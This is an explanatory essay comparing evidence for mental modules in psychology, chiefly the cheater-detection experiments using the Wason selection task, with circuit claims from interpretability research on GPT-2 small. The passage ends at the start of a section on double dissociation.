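# Standards of evidence for dedicated modules in minds and neural networks

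## What does it mean to say that a system contains a dedicated module?

A module is a part of a mind or a neural network that is specialized for one kind of problem. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the early 1980s about how many modules the human mind has and what would count as finding one. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained neural networks now make similar claims about specialized parts, which they usually call "circuits". Both fields try to infer hidden structure from behaviour and from how behaviour changes when a part stops working.

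Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, make the well-known proposal that natural selection gave people a set of mental programs for reasoning about social exchange, including one that detects cheaters. By social exchange they mean deals of the form "if you accept this benefit from me, you must meet my requirement", such as a theatre seat in return for the price of a ticket. A cheater intentionally takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, so the program should not flag someone who honestly forgot to pay. Cosmides and colleagues expect such a program because exchange could not have evolved among people who could not detect cheaters. Much of their evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle in which people look for violations of an if-then rule.

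The example from neural networks is a claim about GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model predicts how a text continues. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", and GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences like this one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 small parts called attention heads.

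The two claims sound alike because each is about the machinery for a particular task. Whether they are the same kind of claim depends on what a module is, and psychologists have never agreed on that.

### Fodor's nine marks

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which revived faculty psychology, the old idea that the mind consists of several fundamentally different mechanisms. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that a mind can be divided into faculties in two ways. The ancient way is by type of operation, so that a single faculty of judgment handles mathematics, politics and music. Franz Joseph Gall, now mostly remembered for phrenology, instead divided the mind by subject matter, with one faculty for music and another for mathematics, and Fodor's modules descend from these faculties.

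Fodor listed nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) goes through them with examples like these:

1. Domain specificity. The system handles only a narrow class of inputs, its domain. Colours, faces and the grammar of sentences are typical domains.
2. Mandatory operation. The system runs whether or not the person wants it to. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
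3. Limited central accessibility. The rest of the mind gets the result but not the steps that led to it. A listener grasps what a sentence means without noticing how the sounds became words.
4. Speed. The system finishes in half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind.
5. Informational encapsulation. While the system works, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
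6. Shallow outputs. The results are cheap to compute and fairly general. Vision might deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture. The system runs on brain circuitry of its own.
8. Characteristic breakdown. Damage can disable the system and leave other abilities more or less intact. Some people with brain injuries can no longer recognize faces but are otherwise normal.
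9. Characteristic development. The system matures on much the same schedule in everyone. Children typically say single words at 12 months and use complex grammar at 24.

For Fodor, a system counts as a module if it has most of the marks "to some interesting extent". He did not mean the marks as a definition, so a system can lack one and still be a module. But some marks matter more than others, and encapsulation is close to essential.

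An encapsulated system uses only its input and its own store of information, so what the person knows or wants doesn't affect it. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The line with the inward arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and found them equal. Fodor's explanation is that the visual system has no access to what the person learned by measuring.

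Samuels distinguishes two easily confused properties. Domain specificity restricts which inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation restricts what other information it can use while processing them. For example, a face recognizer might respond only to faces but work better when its owner expects to meet a particular friend. It would be domain-specific but not encapsulated, because it uses that expectation.

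Researchers still disagree about whether perception is encapsulated, and the Müller-Lyer illusion has become part of the dispute. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in 1966 that adults in Western societies were more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari were nearly immune. These results count against the view that vision develops to a fixed plan. They count much less against encapsulation, because the differences seem to arise in childhood, from years of looking at particular surroundings. Nobody has shown that an adult can make the lines look equal by learning that they are equal. McCauley and Henrich, who used the cross-cultural results to argue against Fodor, accept this limit.

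Speech is harder for Fodor to explain. When experimenters remove the first sound of a word, listeners fill it in based on the rest of the sentence. If "eel" with a missing first sound is "on the axle", they hear "wheel". If it is "on the orange", they hear "peel". Knowledge about axles and oranges does seem to reach the system that processes sounds. Other apparent cases have failed further tests. People who have thrown a heavy ball at a target give larger estimates of its distance than people who have thrown a light one. But the effect vanished when experimenters told people to report only how far away the target looked, so the effort of throwing had probably changed their judgment and not their vision.

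Fodor believed that modules handle perception and language, but not reasoning and decision-making. A person making a decision can draw on anything they know. A fact about plants could in principle bear on a question about stars. A system that can draw on any information is not encapsulated, so Fodor concluded that it cannot be a module. By that standard, a cheater detector is unlikely to be a module, since judging whether somebody cheated seems to require reasoning.

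### The looser notion in evolutionary psychology

Evolutionary psychologists proposed a different standard. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module as any mechanism with a functional specialization, meaning that its job is to process particular information in a particular way. They compare the mind with the body, where the skin, the liver and the aorta are all specialized but share no useful checklist of features, so there is little reason to expect one checklist to fit every specialized part of the mind. A module could be slow, or open to outside information, if its job required it. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, put the idea most plainly, calling a module a "mini-computer" dedicated to one problem, much as the heart is dedicated to pumping blood and the liver to removing poisons.

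Evolutionary psychologists have dropped most of Fodor's conditions on how a module works, but they have added a condition about its past. Barrett and Kurzban use "function" in an evolutionary sense, so a mechanism has the function of detecting cheaters only if natural selection shaped it because detecting cheaters helped earlier humans leave descendants. Biologists call a trait with this kind of history an adaptation.

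Massive modularity is the view that the mind, including the parts used for reasoning and deciding, consists wholly or mostly of modules. Its defenders mean modules in the looser sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has defended the view at greatest length, says it would not be remotely plausible if it meant Fodor's kind of module. He requires only that damage can disable a module separately and that the rest of the mind cannot observe its inner workings.

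In Barrett and Kurzban's loose sense, every system in the brain can count as modular, since each carries out some task. They accept this and suggest asking what a given system computes instead of whether it is modular. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, report that critics find the revised claim banal. Pietraszewski and Wertz side with evolutionary psychology but would give up the unqualified word "modularity", because they think evolutionary psychologists and their critics are describing the mind at different levels of analysis.

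The critics have a point about the bare claim that the mind has modules, but the claim that it has a module for detecting cheaters is more specific. It specifies a domain, an operation and a history, and it could be wrong about any of them. A rival explanation is that people are good at catching cheaters because they have a broader ability. Sperber (2001), in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, asks to what extent a skill that shows up in one domain comes from an autonomous mechanism, and to what extent it comes from a more general ability applied to that domain.

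### The parts of a transformer

Understanding claims about circuits requires knowing the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-2 and most language models since. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the list at each token's position, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

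A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. In the sentence about the drink, a head could pick up information at "Mary" and add it to the stream at the last word, where the model makes its prediction. One set of weights determines where a head takes information from, and another determines what information it moves. The MLP block works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function.

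A "component" here means an attention head or a whole MLP block, which researchers often treat as the smallest part worth considering. Models have far more neurons than components. Those examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

The outputs of the heads simply add up. If x is the stream as it enters an attention layer of GPT-2 small, and h₁(x) to h₁₂(x) are the outputs of that layer's twelve heads, then the stream leaves the layer as

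x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

Whatever an attention head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a component in the second layer can directly affect one in the tenth. This lets researchers draw the whole model as a graph, with components as the nodes and the routes between them as the edges. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges are together responsible for a particular behaviour. Engineers build the heads and blocks into the model, while researchers pick out circuits afterwards, and the same head can belong to many circuits.

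To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it. They run the model as usual but overwrite the part's output to remove its contribution, then see how the model's output changes. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but zero can be an abnormal value for that part, and later parts may rely on its usual average, so using zeros risks breaking more than intended. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used an average instead.

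When researchers replace a part's output with an average, the inputs they average over determine what information is removed. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. The average over these sentences keeps the information that a name stands at a given position, but loses which name it is and the fact that one name is a repeat, which is the clue the task depends on. Researchers can also replace a part's output with its output on one other input, as is also done in a related method called activation patching.

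### Four claims

Someone who says a system has a module for a task may be making any of four claims about a part of that system. A claim of involvement is that the part makes a causal difference to the task. A claim of specificity is that removing the part harms this task much more than others. A claim about role identifies which operation the part performs. A claim about origin is that the part exists because it performs that operation.

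A part of a system can be involved in a function without being specific to it. Suppose a driver charges a phone from the cigarette-lighter socket of an old car, and a visitor who has never seen a car wants to find its phone-charging module. The visitor disconnects the battery, and the phone stops charging. This shows that the battery is involved in charging, but the headlights and horn have stopped working too, so the battery is not specific to charging.

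Next the visitor reconnects the battery and pulls the fuse on the wire to the socket. The phone stops charging again, but this time everything else in the car still works, so the fuse is involved specifically in charging the phone. The adapter converts the battery's 12 volts into the 5 volts the phone needs, and the fuse just lets current through until there is too much of it. The visitor could still mistake the fuse for the converter, because the experiment would have come out the same way if it were.

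Finally the visitor removes the socket. Charging stops and nothing else does, because this driver does not smoke. The visitor says that the socket supplies the phone with current. The claims about involvement, specificity and role are correct, but the claim about origin is false, because the manufacturer put the socket there to heat a cigarette lighter. If the visitor had described the role more broadly, as supplying current to small devices, the claim about origin would have been roughly right. The cheater detector has a similar problem, because a mechanism for detecting cheating in exchanges and one for detecting broken rules in general could look much the same in a single experiment.

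Ablation most directly tests whether a component is involved in a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component eliminates the behaviour, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither definition involves other tasks. Li and Subramani point out that a component may be critical to one task only because it is critical to every task, like the battery in a car. Showing that a component is specific to one task therefore requires testing it on others, and the result can only be as good as the choice of those tasks.

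Showing a component's causal role takes more evidence than showing its causal relevance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates the two because the same ablation effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. It recommends stating the supposed operation and deriving predictions from it. Samuels recalls an old complaint that raises a similar problem in psychology: faculty psychologists explained the capacity to perceive by a faculty of perception, which only describes the capacity again. "Cheater detector" risks being the same sort of label unless someone specifies what information the detector takes in and what it does with that information.

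Many useful effects are by-products of traits that originated for other reasons. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of surfing. People can surf because they have an excellent sense of balance, but natural selection favoured that sense because it helped people to walk on two legs. In a neural network, the counterpart of natural selection is training, which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better and can also produce by-products. In the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found some heads of a type already known for continuing repeated sequences of text. Training may well have produced these heads because repetition is common in all kinds of text, and not because of sentences about who gave what to whom.

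Applied to the two examples, the four claims look like this:

| Claim | Cheater detector | Circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | A particular mechanism contributes when people catch cheaters | The 26 heads contribute when the model picks the right name |
| Specificity | Losing the mechanism would harm reasoning about cheating much more than other reasoning | Ablating the heads harms this task much more than other tasks |
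| Role | The mechanism looks for people who take a benefit and intentionally fail to meet the requirement | The heads find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other one |
| Origin | Natural selection favoured the mechanism because it caught cheaters | Training produced the heads because they helped with such sentences |

Cosmides and colleagues are committed to everything in the middle column. Calling something a "circuit" is a weaker claim. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which is a claim about involvement. Their account of what the heads do adds a claim about role. Even if that account is correct, the 26 heads could be just as important to many other tasks.

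## Did the cheater-detection experiments find a module?

The cheater-detection experiments use the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966 to see whether people test a rule by looking for cases that would break it. The experimenter presents an if-then rule and four cards, which have information on both sides but only one side visible. People have to pick out only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

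### The puzzle, card by card

Buller (2005), in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Emperor's New Paradigm*, compares two versions of the puzzle. The abstract version uses cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an R on one side, it has a 2 on the other. The four cards show R, J, 2 and 8.

- R: turn it over. Any number but 2 on the back would break the rule.
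- J: leave it. The rule allows any number behind a J.
- 2: leave it. If there is an R on the back, the card obeys the rule. If there is some other letter, the rule does not apply.
- 8: turn it over. An R on the back would break the rule.

Psychologists write such rules as "if P, then Q" and label the cards accordingly, so the R is P, the J is not-P, the 2 is Q and the 8 is not-Q. The right answer is P and not-Q, whatever the rule is about, because only a card that combines P with not-Q can break it. In the results Buller tabulates, 4% of people gave this answer, the R and the 8. Another 46% chose P and Q, the R and the 2, and 33% chose the R alone.

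In the other version, people imagine enforcing a law: "If a person is drinking beer, then that person must be over 19." The four cards represent customers in a bar and read "drinking beer", "drinking Coke", "22 years old" and "16 years old". The beer drinker might be too young, and the 16-year-old might be drinking beer, so the cards to check are again P and not-Q. This time 73% of people chose them, and nobody chose P and Q.

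Psychologists call this a content effect, because the two puzzles seem to differ only in what they are about. It surprised anyone who thought that people reason by applying the rules of logic, which apply regardless of subject matter. Familiar material often failed to help, which counted against the obvious explanation that people do better with it. People did poorly with rules about which drinks go with which foods, and rules about how somebody travels to a particular city helped in some experiments but not in others.

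In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) reviewed the published experiments. All 16 experiments with rules like the drinking law had produced a large content effect. Of 19 experiments with other everyday rules, three had produced a large effect, two a weak one and 14 none. Cosmides calls rules like the drinking law social contracts, in which a person who takes a benefit has to meet a requirement.

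### Cassava root and tattoos

Cosmides predicted these results from the idea that people have a mental procedure for finding cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. The procedure would check anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not met the requirement. With the drinking law, that means checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. These are also the logically correct choices, so a person who was only looking for cheaters would seem to be reasoning logically.

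People already know about drinking ages, so Cosmides needed an unfamiliar social contract. One of her rules was "If a man eats cassava root, then he must have a tattoo." In the story that went with it, men on an island get a facial tattoo when they marry. Cassava root is a prized aphrodisiac, while molo nuts, the alternative, taste nasty. The islanders disapprove of sex outside marriage, so the elders reserve cassava root for married men.

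Other students read the same rule with a story that made it a plain description. In this story, both foods are ordinary staples and the married men happen to live at the end of the island where cassava grows, so the rule involves no benefit or requirement.

In the first experiment, which used this rule and another equally strange one, 75% of students chose P and not-Q when the story presented the rule as a social contract, compared with 21% when it presented the rule as a description. For a familiar factual rule about travel, 46% did. In a second experiment, which used private deals instead of laws, the figures were 71%, 25% and 38%. Each experiment tested only 24 Harvard undergraduates, but the contrast was large both times. Cosmides and other researchers have since found that the Shiwiar people of the Ecuadorian Amazon also do well with social contracts. Familiarity cannot explain why students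 did better with an imaginary island's marriage customs than with a rule about ordinary journeys.

Social contracts may also have produced these results by helping people to reason logically, for instance by holding their interest. To test this, Cosmides switched the two halves of the rule, so that it read "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root." The cheater is still an unmarried man eating cassava root, but P is now the tattoo and Q is the cassava root, so the logically correct cards are different.

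| Card | Looking for cheaters | Following logic, original rule | Following logic, switched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | Turn over | Turn over | Leave |
| Eats molo nuts | Leave | Leave | Turn over |
| Has a tattoo | Leave | Leave | Turn over |
| Has no tattoo | Turn over | Turn over | Leave |

With switched laws, 67% of students chose the two cards that could reveal a cheater, not-P and Q, and with switched private deals 75% did. Only one student out of 48 chose the logically correct cards. People almost never choose not-P and Q in other versions of the puzzle.

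Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug separated cheating from logic by keeping a rule's wording the same and changing the role people imagined themselves in. *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1992) describes their experiments. One rule was that if an employee gets a pension, the employee must have worked for the firm for at least ten years. Gigerenzer and Hug told some people to imagine that they were the employer and others that they were an employee. The employers mostly checked the person with a pension and the person who had worked for less than ten years. The employees mostly checked the person without a pension and the person who had worked for ten years or more. Each group was looking for how the other side could cheat.

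These results show that people are not applying textbook logic to the exact words of the rule. But people rarely take words so literally. A parent who says "If you tidy your room, you can watch a film" also means that the child can't watch the film if the room stays untidy. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that people understand the switched rules in the same way, and Buller agrees. The island story makes clear that the elders want to keep cassava root from unmarried men, so readers take the switched sentence as a clumsy statement of that law. Under that law, the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava root are the logically correct cards.

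Cosmides and Tooby accept that people add the missing half of the bargain. They expected this, because anyone reasoning about an exchange has to work out who is now entitled to what. The two sides disagree about whether people need a special program for social exchange to do this. The switched rules can't settle that question, because both accounts predict that people will choose the same cards.

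### Cheating or permission?

The drinking law and the cassava law are also rules about permission. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people have a general set of rules for reasoning about permissions, which they called a permission schema. They thought that people acquire it from experience with many kinds of regulation. It contains four rules:

1. If someone takes the action, they must meet the precondition.
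2. If they do not take the action, they need not meet the precondition.
3. If they meet the precondition, they may take the action.
4. If they do not meet the precondition, they must not take the action.

The first rule leads people to check anyone who has taken the action, and the fourth to check anyone who has not met the precondition. For a social contract, a cheater detector would choose the same cards. The schema even explains the switched cassava rule, which has the same order as the third rule on the list. The choices of Gigerenzer and Hug's employees are harder to explain, because only one combination of cards can break a permission rule, no matter who is checking. But Cheng and Holyoak also proposed a similar schema for obligations, which might cover the employer's duty to pay the pension.

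Cheng and Holyoak tested a permission rule with almost no content, which said only that anyone taking action A must first satisfy precondition P. 61% of people solved the problem using this rule, compared with 19% for a problem about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the comparison was unfair because the permission problem stated the rule twice and described an authority checking regulations, while the problem about letters and numbers did neither.

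A better test compares permission rules that involve a benefit with ones that don't. If people reason with a permission schema, they should do equally well on both. Cosmides and Tooby used the rule that a student assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In one story, Grover High was the better school, the people of Grover City paid higher taxes for it, and some parents might have cheated to get their children in. In the other, the schools were equally good, the rule helped officials plan how many teachers each school needed, and an absent-minded secretary might have made mistakes. Across four experiments, including some with switched rules, 75% of people gave the expected answer to the social contracts and 21% to the other permission rules. But besides the benefit, the stories differed in whether anyone might have broken the rule on purpose.

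Cosmides and colleagues later reported an experiment with three versions that differed by only a few words. In one, tribal elders have made a law that anyone going out at night must tie a small piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. In another, the law applies to anyone staying home at night, and in the third, to anyone taking out the garbage. Each version was given to 25 students, who presumably saw going out as a treat, staying home as neutral and taking out the garbage as a chore.

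| Law applies to anyone who is | Chose P and not-Q |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 80% |
| Staying home at night | 52% |
| Taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Taking out the garbage, with the rock as protection against a hazard | 72% |

The drop of 28 percentage points between going out and staying home is hard to explain if people treat all permissions alike. The drop amounts to only seven people, but Cosmides and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied a problem about the department store Sears. 72% of people solved it when the rule required a manager's approval for sales over $30, 48% when it required a manager's signature on blue inventory forms, and 32% when it only specified which bin the blue forms went in.

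The last row of the first table complicates their explanation. Nobody cheats by failing to protect themselves from a hazard, yet people solved the precautionary version nearly as often as the version about going out. Cosmides and colleagues think a separate mechanism handles precautions. Other psychologists think one mechanism handles any rule about what people must do, at least when something valuable is at stake.

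The two proposals make different predictions about accidental violations. A person who forgets a gas mask is in as much danger as one who deliberately leaves it behind, so a mechanism for precautions should treat the two alike. A cheater detector should treat them differently, because an honest mistake does not show that someone is a cheater. Cosmides and colleagues tested the second prediction with another version of the school rule. Participants imagined supervising four volunteers who assigned students to schools, and checked whether any of the students' documents broke the rule.

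When the volunteers were mothers who handled their own children's documents and might have cheated, 68% of participants chose the right cards, compared with 27% when the volunteers were forgetful elderly ladies who might have made mistakes. In a third version, where the volunteers wanted to break the rule to make their supervisor look incompetent rather than to get a child into the better school, 45% chose the right cards.

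A larger experiment independently varied whether the volunteers intended to break the rule, would gain from breaking it, and could easily break it. To make cheating difficult, some stories replaced the students' names with code numbers. When all three facts pointed towards cheating, 64% of people chose the right cards. With any two, the figure was about 46%, and with one or none it was about 26%. Accidents are not simply harder to think about, since in earlier work that Cosmides and colleagues cite, Laurence Fiddick found that people are equally good at spotting deliberate and accidental violations of precautions.

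People who get cheated usually lose something, so people may be looking for losses and only happen to find cheaters. Fiddick and Rutherford (2006), in *Looking for loss in all the wrong places*, tried to separate these explanations and concluded that avoiding loss does not explain cheater detection. The school experiments also suggest this, because the taxpayers lose just as much when a volunteer makes a mistake as when one cheats.

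Together these experiments are strong evidence against a permission schema that ignores benefits and intentions, but weaker evidence that permission itself makes no difference. About half the participants solved the problem about staying home, even though it involved neither a benefit nor a hazard. That is well below 80% but far above the 4% who solved the abstract problem in Buller's table. The comparison is rough because the people and procedures were different, but people could still have a general ability to reason about permissions that works better when someone might be cheating.

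### Do people reason about the cards at all?

Sperber and Girotto doubt that the selection task measures reasoning of any kind. In 1995 they and Francesco Cara proposed that people choose the cards that intuitively seem relevant. To understand any sentence, a listener has to work out why the speaker said it, and this makes some facts seem more relevant than others. By the time people have understood the problem, some cards already seem relevant, and they trust that impression when they choose.

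Sperber, Cara and Girotto turned this idea into a recipe for making the task easy. The experimenter chooses a rule for which P without Q is easier to imagine than P with Q, and writes a story that makes it more important to know whether P without Q occurs. The rule should also sound like something a person would naturally say in that situation.

One of their problems followed this recipe with a purely factual claim, in a story where nobody takes a benefit without meeting a requirement. A journalist visits a principality with no unemployment benefits and no right to work. Its prince boasts that the economy takes care of everyone, so "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". The cards show a 32-year-old, a 79-year-old, someone with a job and someone without one. People already have an idea of P without Q, the unemployed person, and finding one would show that the prince is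 wrong. The right cards are the 32-year-old and the person without a job, and 70% of people chose them. In a control version of the same story, the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, and only 25% solved it.

Girotto, Sperber and two colleagues then took a single deontic rule, one about what people are permitted or required to do, and made it easy or hard by changing the story. The rule was that anyone travelling to East Africa must be immunized against cholera. When the story said the rule was in force and asked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62% of people chose P and not-Q. When the story said the rule was no longer in force but some misinformed clients might have followed it anyway, only 15% chose P and not-Q, while 71% chose P and Q, the cards that could reveal someone who had been immunized for nothing.

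A cheater detector could also explain part of this result, because nobody can cheat on a rule that no longer exists, so the detector would have nothing to detect. But that would not explain why so many people chose the same wrong pair. The relevance account explains that choice, because a client might complain about an unnecessary injection.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby accepted in their 2000 reply that people might solve many versions of the task by a feeling for relevance, but argued that a specialized mechanism should take priority over a general one when both can handle the same problem. On this view, the unemployment problem shows only what people do when there is no cheating to look for. Sperber and Girotto answer that the two mechanisms don't receive the same input, because people have to understand a story before they can tell that it describes a bargain. If understanding the story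 already makes the right cards stand out, people may not need a cheater detector to choose them.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby also pointed to a case where the two accounts should make different predictions. A law usually forbids something, so it draws attention to people who break it. A trade is meant to give both sides something, so the relevance account should predict that people look for completed trades (P and Q) rather than cheaters. But in Cosmides's experiments, people had looked for cheaters in trades too.

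Sperber and Girotto accepted the prediction but questioned the experiments. In one of Cosmides's trading scenarios, a ruthless chief called Big Kiku promises cassava root to hungry men if they get a tattoo. The instructions asked whether Big Kiku had got away with cheating any of them. No special mechanism is needed to explain why people look for cheaters when an experimenter tells them to.

To find out how much the question mattered, Sperber and Girotto wrote a story in which tourists visiting an island agree with its people to exchange a can of tomato sauce for a bracelet. They asked 30 Italian students only whether the participants had respected the rule. None chose the cards that could reveal a cheater, and 63% chose P and Q. Another 30 students read the same story, but the instructions also asked whether the islanders had cheated any tourists. In this group, 57% chose the cards that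 could reveal a cheater and none chose P and Q.

A swap on the spot leaves little room for cheating, so Sperber and Girotto tried a trade in which the tourist takes a bracelet and promises to send a picture from Italy later. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 50% of people chose P and Q and 17% chose the cheater's cards. When they did, the figures were 13% and 47%. Sperber and Girotto then described a company that sells a miracle cure for insomnia by post. This time 44% checked for cheating and 16% chose P and Q, although the instructions didn't mention cheating. Sperber and Girotto had predicted this, because a purchase from a company is unremarkable and buyers already distrust miracle cures.

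They also argued that people easily find cheaters when told to look for them because a cheater is just someone with two features: they have taken the benefit and have not met the requirement. If so, people should be equally good at finding members of any other category with two features. In the experiment, 68% of people chose the right cards when told to look for possible cheaters, and 73% did when told to look for possible gliders, which are aircraft without engines.

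An earlier experiment by Cosmides and Tooby suggests that examples of a category with two features aren't always easy to find. They gave 75 Stanford students social contracts like those in the cheating experiments, but asked them to look for altruists, meaning people who provide what the bargain requires without taking the benefit due in return. Between 8% and 28% chose the right cards, depending on the story. When Cosmides and Tooby replaced "altruistically" with "selflessly" for another 75 students, between 12% and 40% chose correctly, still far below the average of 74% for comparable problems about cheaters. However, people may also disagree more about what counts as altruism than about what counts as a glider.

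Sperber and Girotto's results seriously weaken the evidence from private trades, but they have less force against the later experiments by Cosmides and colleagues. In the red-rock problem, the researchers asked only whether anyone had broken the law, and in every version of the school problem they asked whether any documents broke the rule. The stories varied, and some raised the possibility of cheating, but the question and the rule that people had to understand stayed the same.

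A defender of the relevance account could say that a deliberate violation seems more worth finding than an accidental one. Cosmides and colleagues reply that the most relevant discovery would be that volunteers were benefiting from deliberate violations despite the code numbers, since this would show that the safeguards had failed. Yet only 46% of people solved the version with code numbers, compared with 64% when there were no safeguards. Both this reply and the relevance account's predictions depend on a judgement about what people find relevant. The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers measured relevance independently, before anyone saw the cards.

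Sperber and Girotto think that the ability to understand what other people mean is itself an evolved module, and that it guides people's choices in the selection task. They also think that a cheater detector might exist, but they conclude that the selection task has not tested for one.

### Do factual and deontic rules have the same logic?

Fodor suggested a simpler explanation. The experiments seem to show that content affects reasoning because they compare rules with the same form, "if P, then Q". But perhaps the rules only look alike. Buller develops this argument with two examples:

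- If it's snowing in Chicago, then my flight has been cancelled.
- If you drive a motor vehicle, then you must have a valid driver's license.

The sentence about the flight makes a factual claim that one thing depends on another. The sentence about driving imposes a requirement, having a license, and specifies when it applies. Buller points out that denying the two sentences has different implications. On the standard logical treatment, denying the claim about the flight means accepting that it is snowing and that the flight is still on. Denying the rule about driving means only that drivers don't need a license, not that anybody is driving.

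If Buller is right, the drinking law states a requirement, to be over 19, that applies to people who drink beer. That makes the requirement prominent, so people notice the 16-year-old. They would be applying general logic to two kinds of sentence. Buller adds that factual rules need not be hard, though experimenters often use arbitrary ones, such as a link between a letter and a number. Buller cites experiments in which 69% to 90% of people chose P and not-Q when the factual rule described a practical connection, like the one between snow and flights.

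Those figures undermine any argument based on how badly people do with factual rules. But a difference between factual and deontic rules can't explain differences among deontic rules. The laws about going out, staying home and taking out the garbage are all about what someone must do, and they have the same form. The school rule was the same whether its possible violators were mothers or forgetful old ladies. Even Cosmides's abstract problem used a deontic rule, about how clerks must mark students' documents, and only 25% to 29% of participants solved it in her first two experiments.

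An explicit "must" doesn't seem to matter much either. Three of the four social contracts in those experiments didn't contain the word, and students still did well on them. Buller could answer that people infer the missing "must" from the story. If so, the form of the sentence is not enough to predict what people will do, and a theory also has to explain how they make that inference. The disagreement is then again about whether they use a special program for exchange or a general ability to understand what others mean.

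### Good answers without cheaters

The psychologists Carlisle and Shafir looked for problems that would fully separate good performance from the presence of cheating in the story. Their first two studies used stories that gave people no reason to look for cheaters. People still did well with ordinary rules and worse with switched ones, a pattern that other researchers had attributed to cheater detection. In their third study, people did well on problems that did not involve cheating and poorly on problems that did.

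Whether a story involves cheating is therefore a poor guide to whether people will solve the problem. The unemployment problem and the trade in tomato sauce support the same conclusion. These results mean that good performance is not enough to infer a cheater detector, but they do not refute the detector, because people could have several ways of solving the task. Cosmides and colleagues also expect poor performance on some social contracts, such as those that people break only by accident. An argument for the detector needs a pattern that other explanations do not predict, and the effects of benefit and intention are the best candidates so far.

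### What a contrast in behaviour can establish

A difference in how people respond to two kinds of problem does not show that different parts of the mind deal with them. For example, a speech-recognition program might make far fewer mistakes in English than in Welsh because it has a separate part for English, or because it uses the same parts for both languages but was trained on more English. An engineer could not tell which was true by counting its mistakes.

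Careful contrasts can still rule out explanations. Cosmides's island rules showed that people don't need familiar material, and Gigerenzer and Hug's pension rule showed that they don't apply textbook logic to the literal words. The red rocks and the school volunteers ruled out a permission schema that takes no account of benefits or intentions. The remaining claim is about what people's reasoning is sensitive to, which is a step towards describing the role of whatever mechanism they use.

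That sensitivity seems to be graded rather than all-or-nothing. In the large school experiment, performance fell by about 20 percentage points when the story removed one sign of cheating and by about another 20 when it removed a second. Cosmides and colleagues interpret each sign as a cue that activates the cheater detector more strongly. But the percentages alone don't favour that interpretation over the possibility that each sign simply made people think violations were more likely or more worth checking.

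Even if there is a cheater detector, it is not a module in Fodor's sense. Cosmides and colleagues say that it has to draw on what people know about family ties, intentions and causes. For example, a mother's chance to benefit from the school rule depends on one of the students being her child. They regard the detector as informationally encapsulated only in a very weak sense, because it needs information in the form of a benefit and a requirement. They claim that it has a special job, but card choices alone can't establish that natural selection gave it that job.

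To show that a separate mechanism detects cheaters, researchers would need to find people who have lost that ability but can still solve equally difficult problems of other kinds. Cosmides and colleagues cite a case that appears to come close. R.M., a patient with brain damage, had trouble reasoning about social contracts but not about precautions.

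## What can brain damage show about separate mechanisms?

When brain damage takes away one ability and leaves another intact, psychologists say the two abilities dissociate. R.M. had trouble with social contracts but not with precautions. This is a single dissociation because it shows the difference in only one direction.

Single dissociations are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since the ability a patient has lost may be the harder one. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) cites Karl Lashley, who destroyed parts of rats' brains and then tested the rats in mazes. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed their performance in a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% did not affect it in a simpler one. This result doesn't require separate mechanisms for complex and simple mazes, because the complex maze may demand more of the same cortex. Similarly, a patient who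 can read common words but not rare ones has probably not lost a module for rare words.

### Two patients with opposite problems

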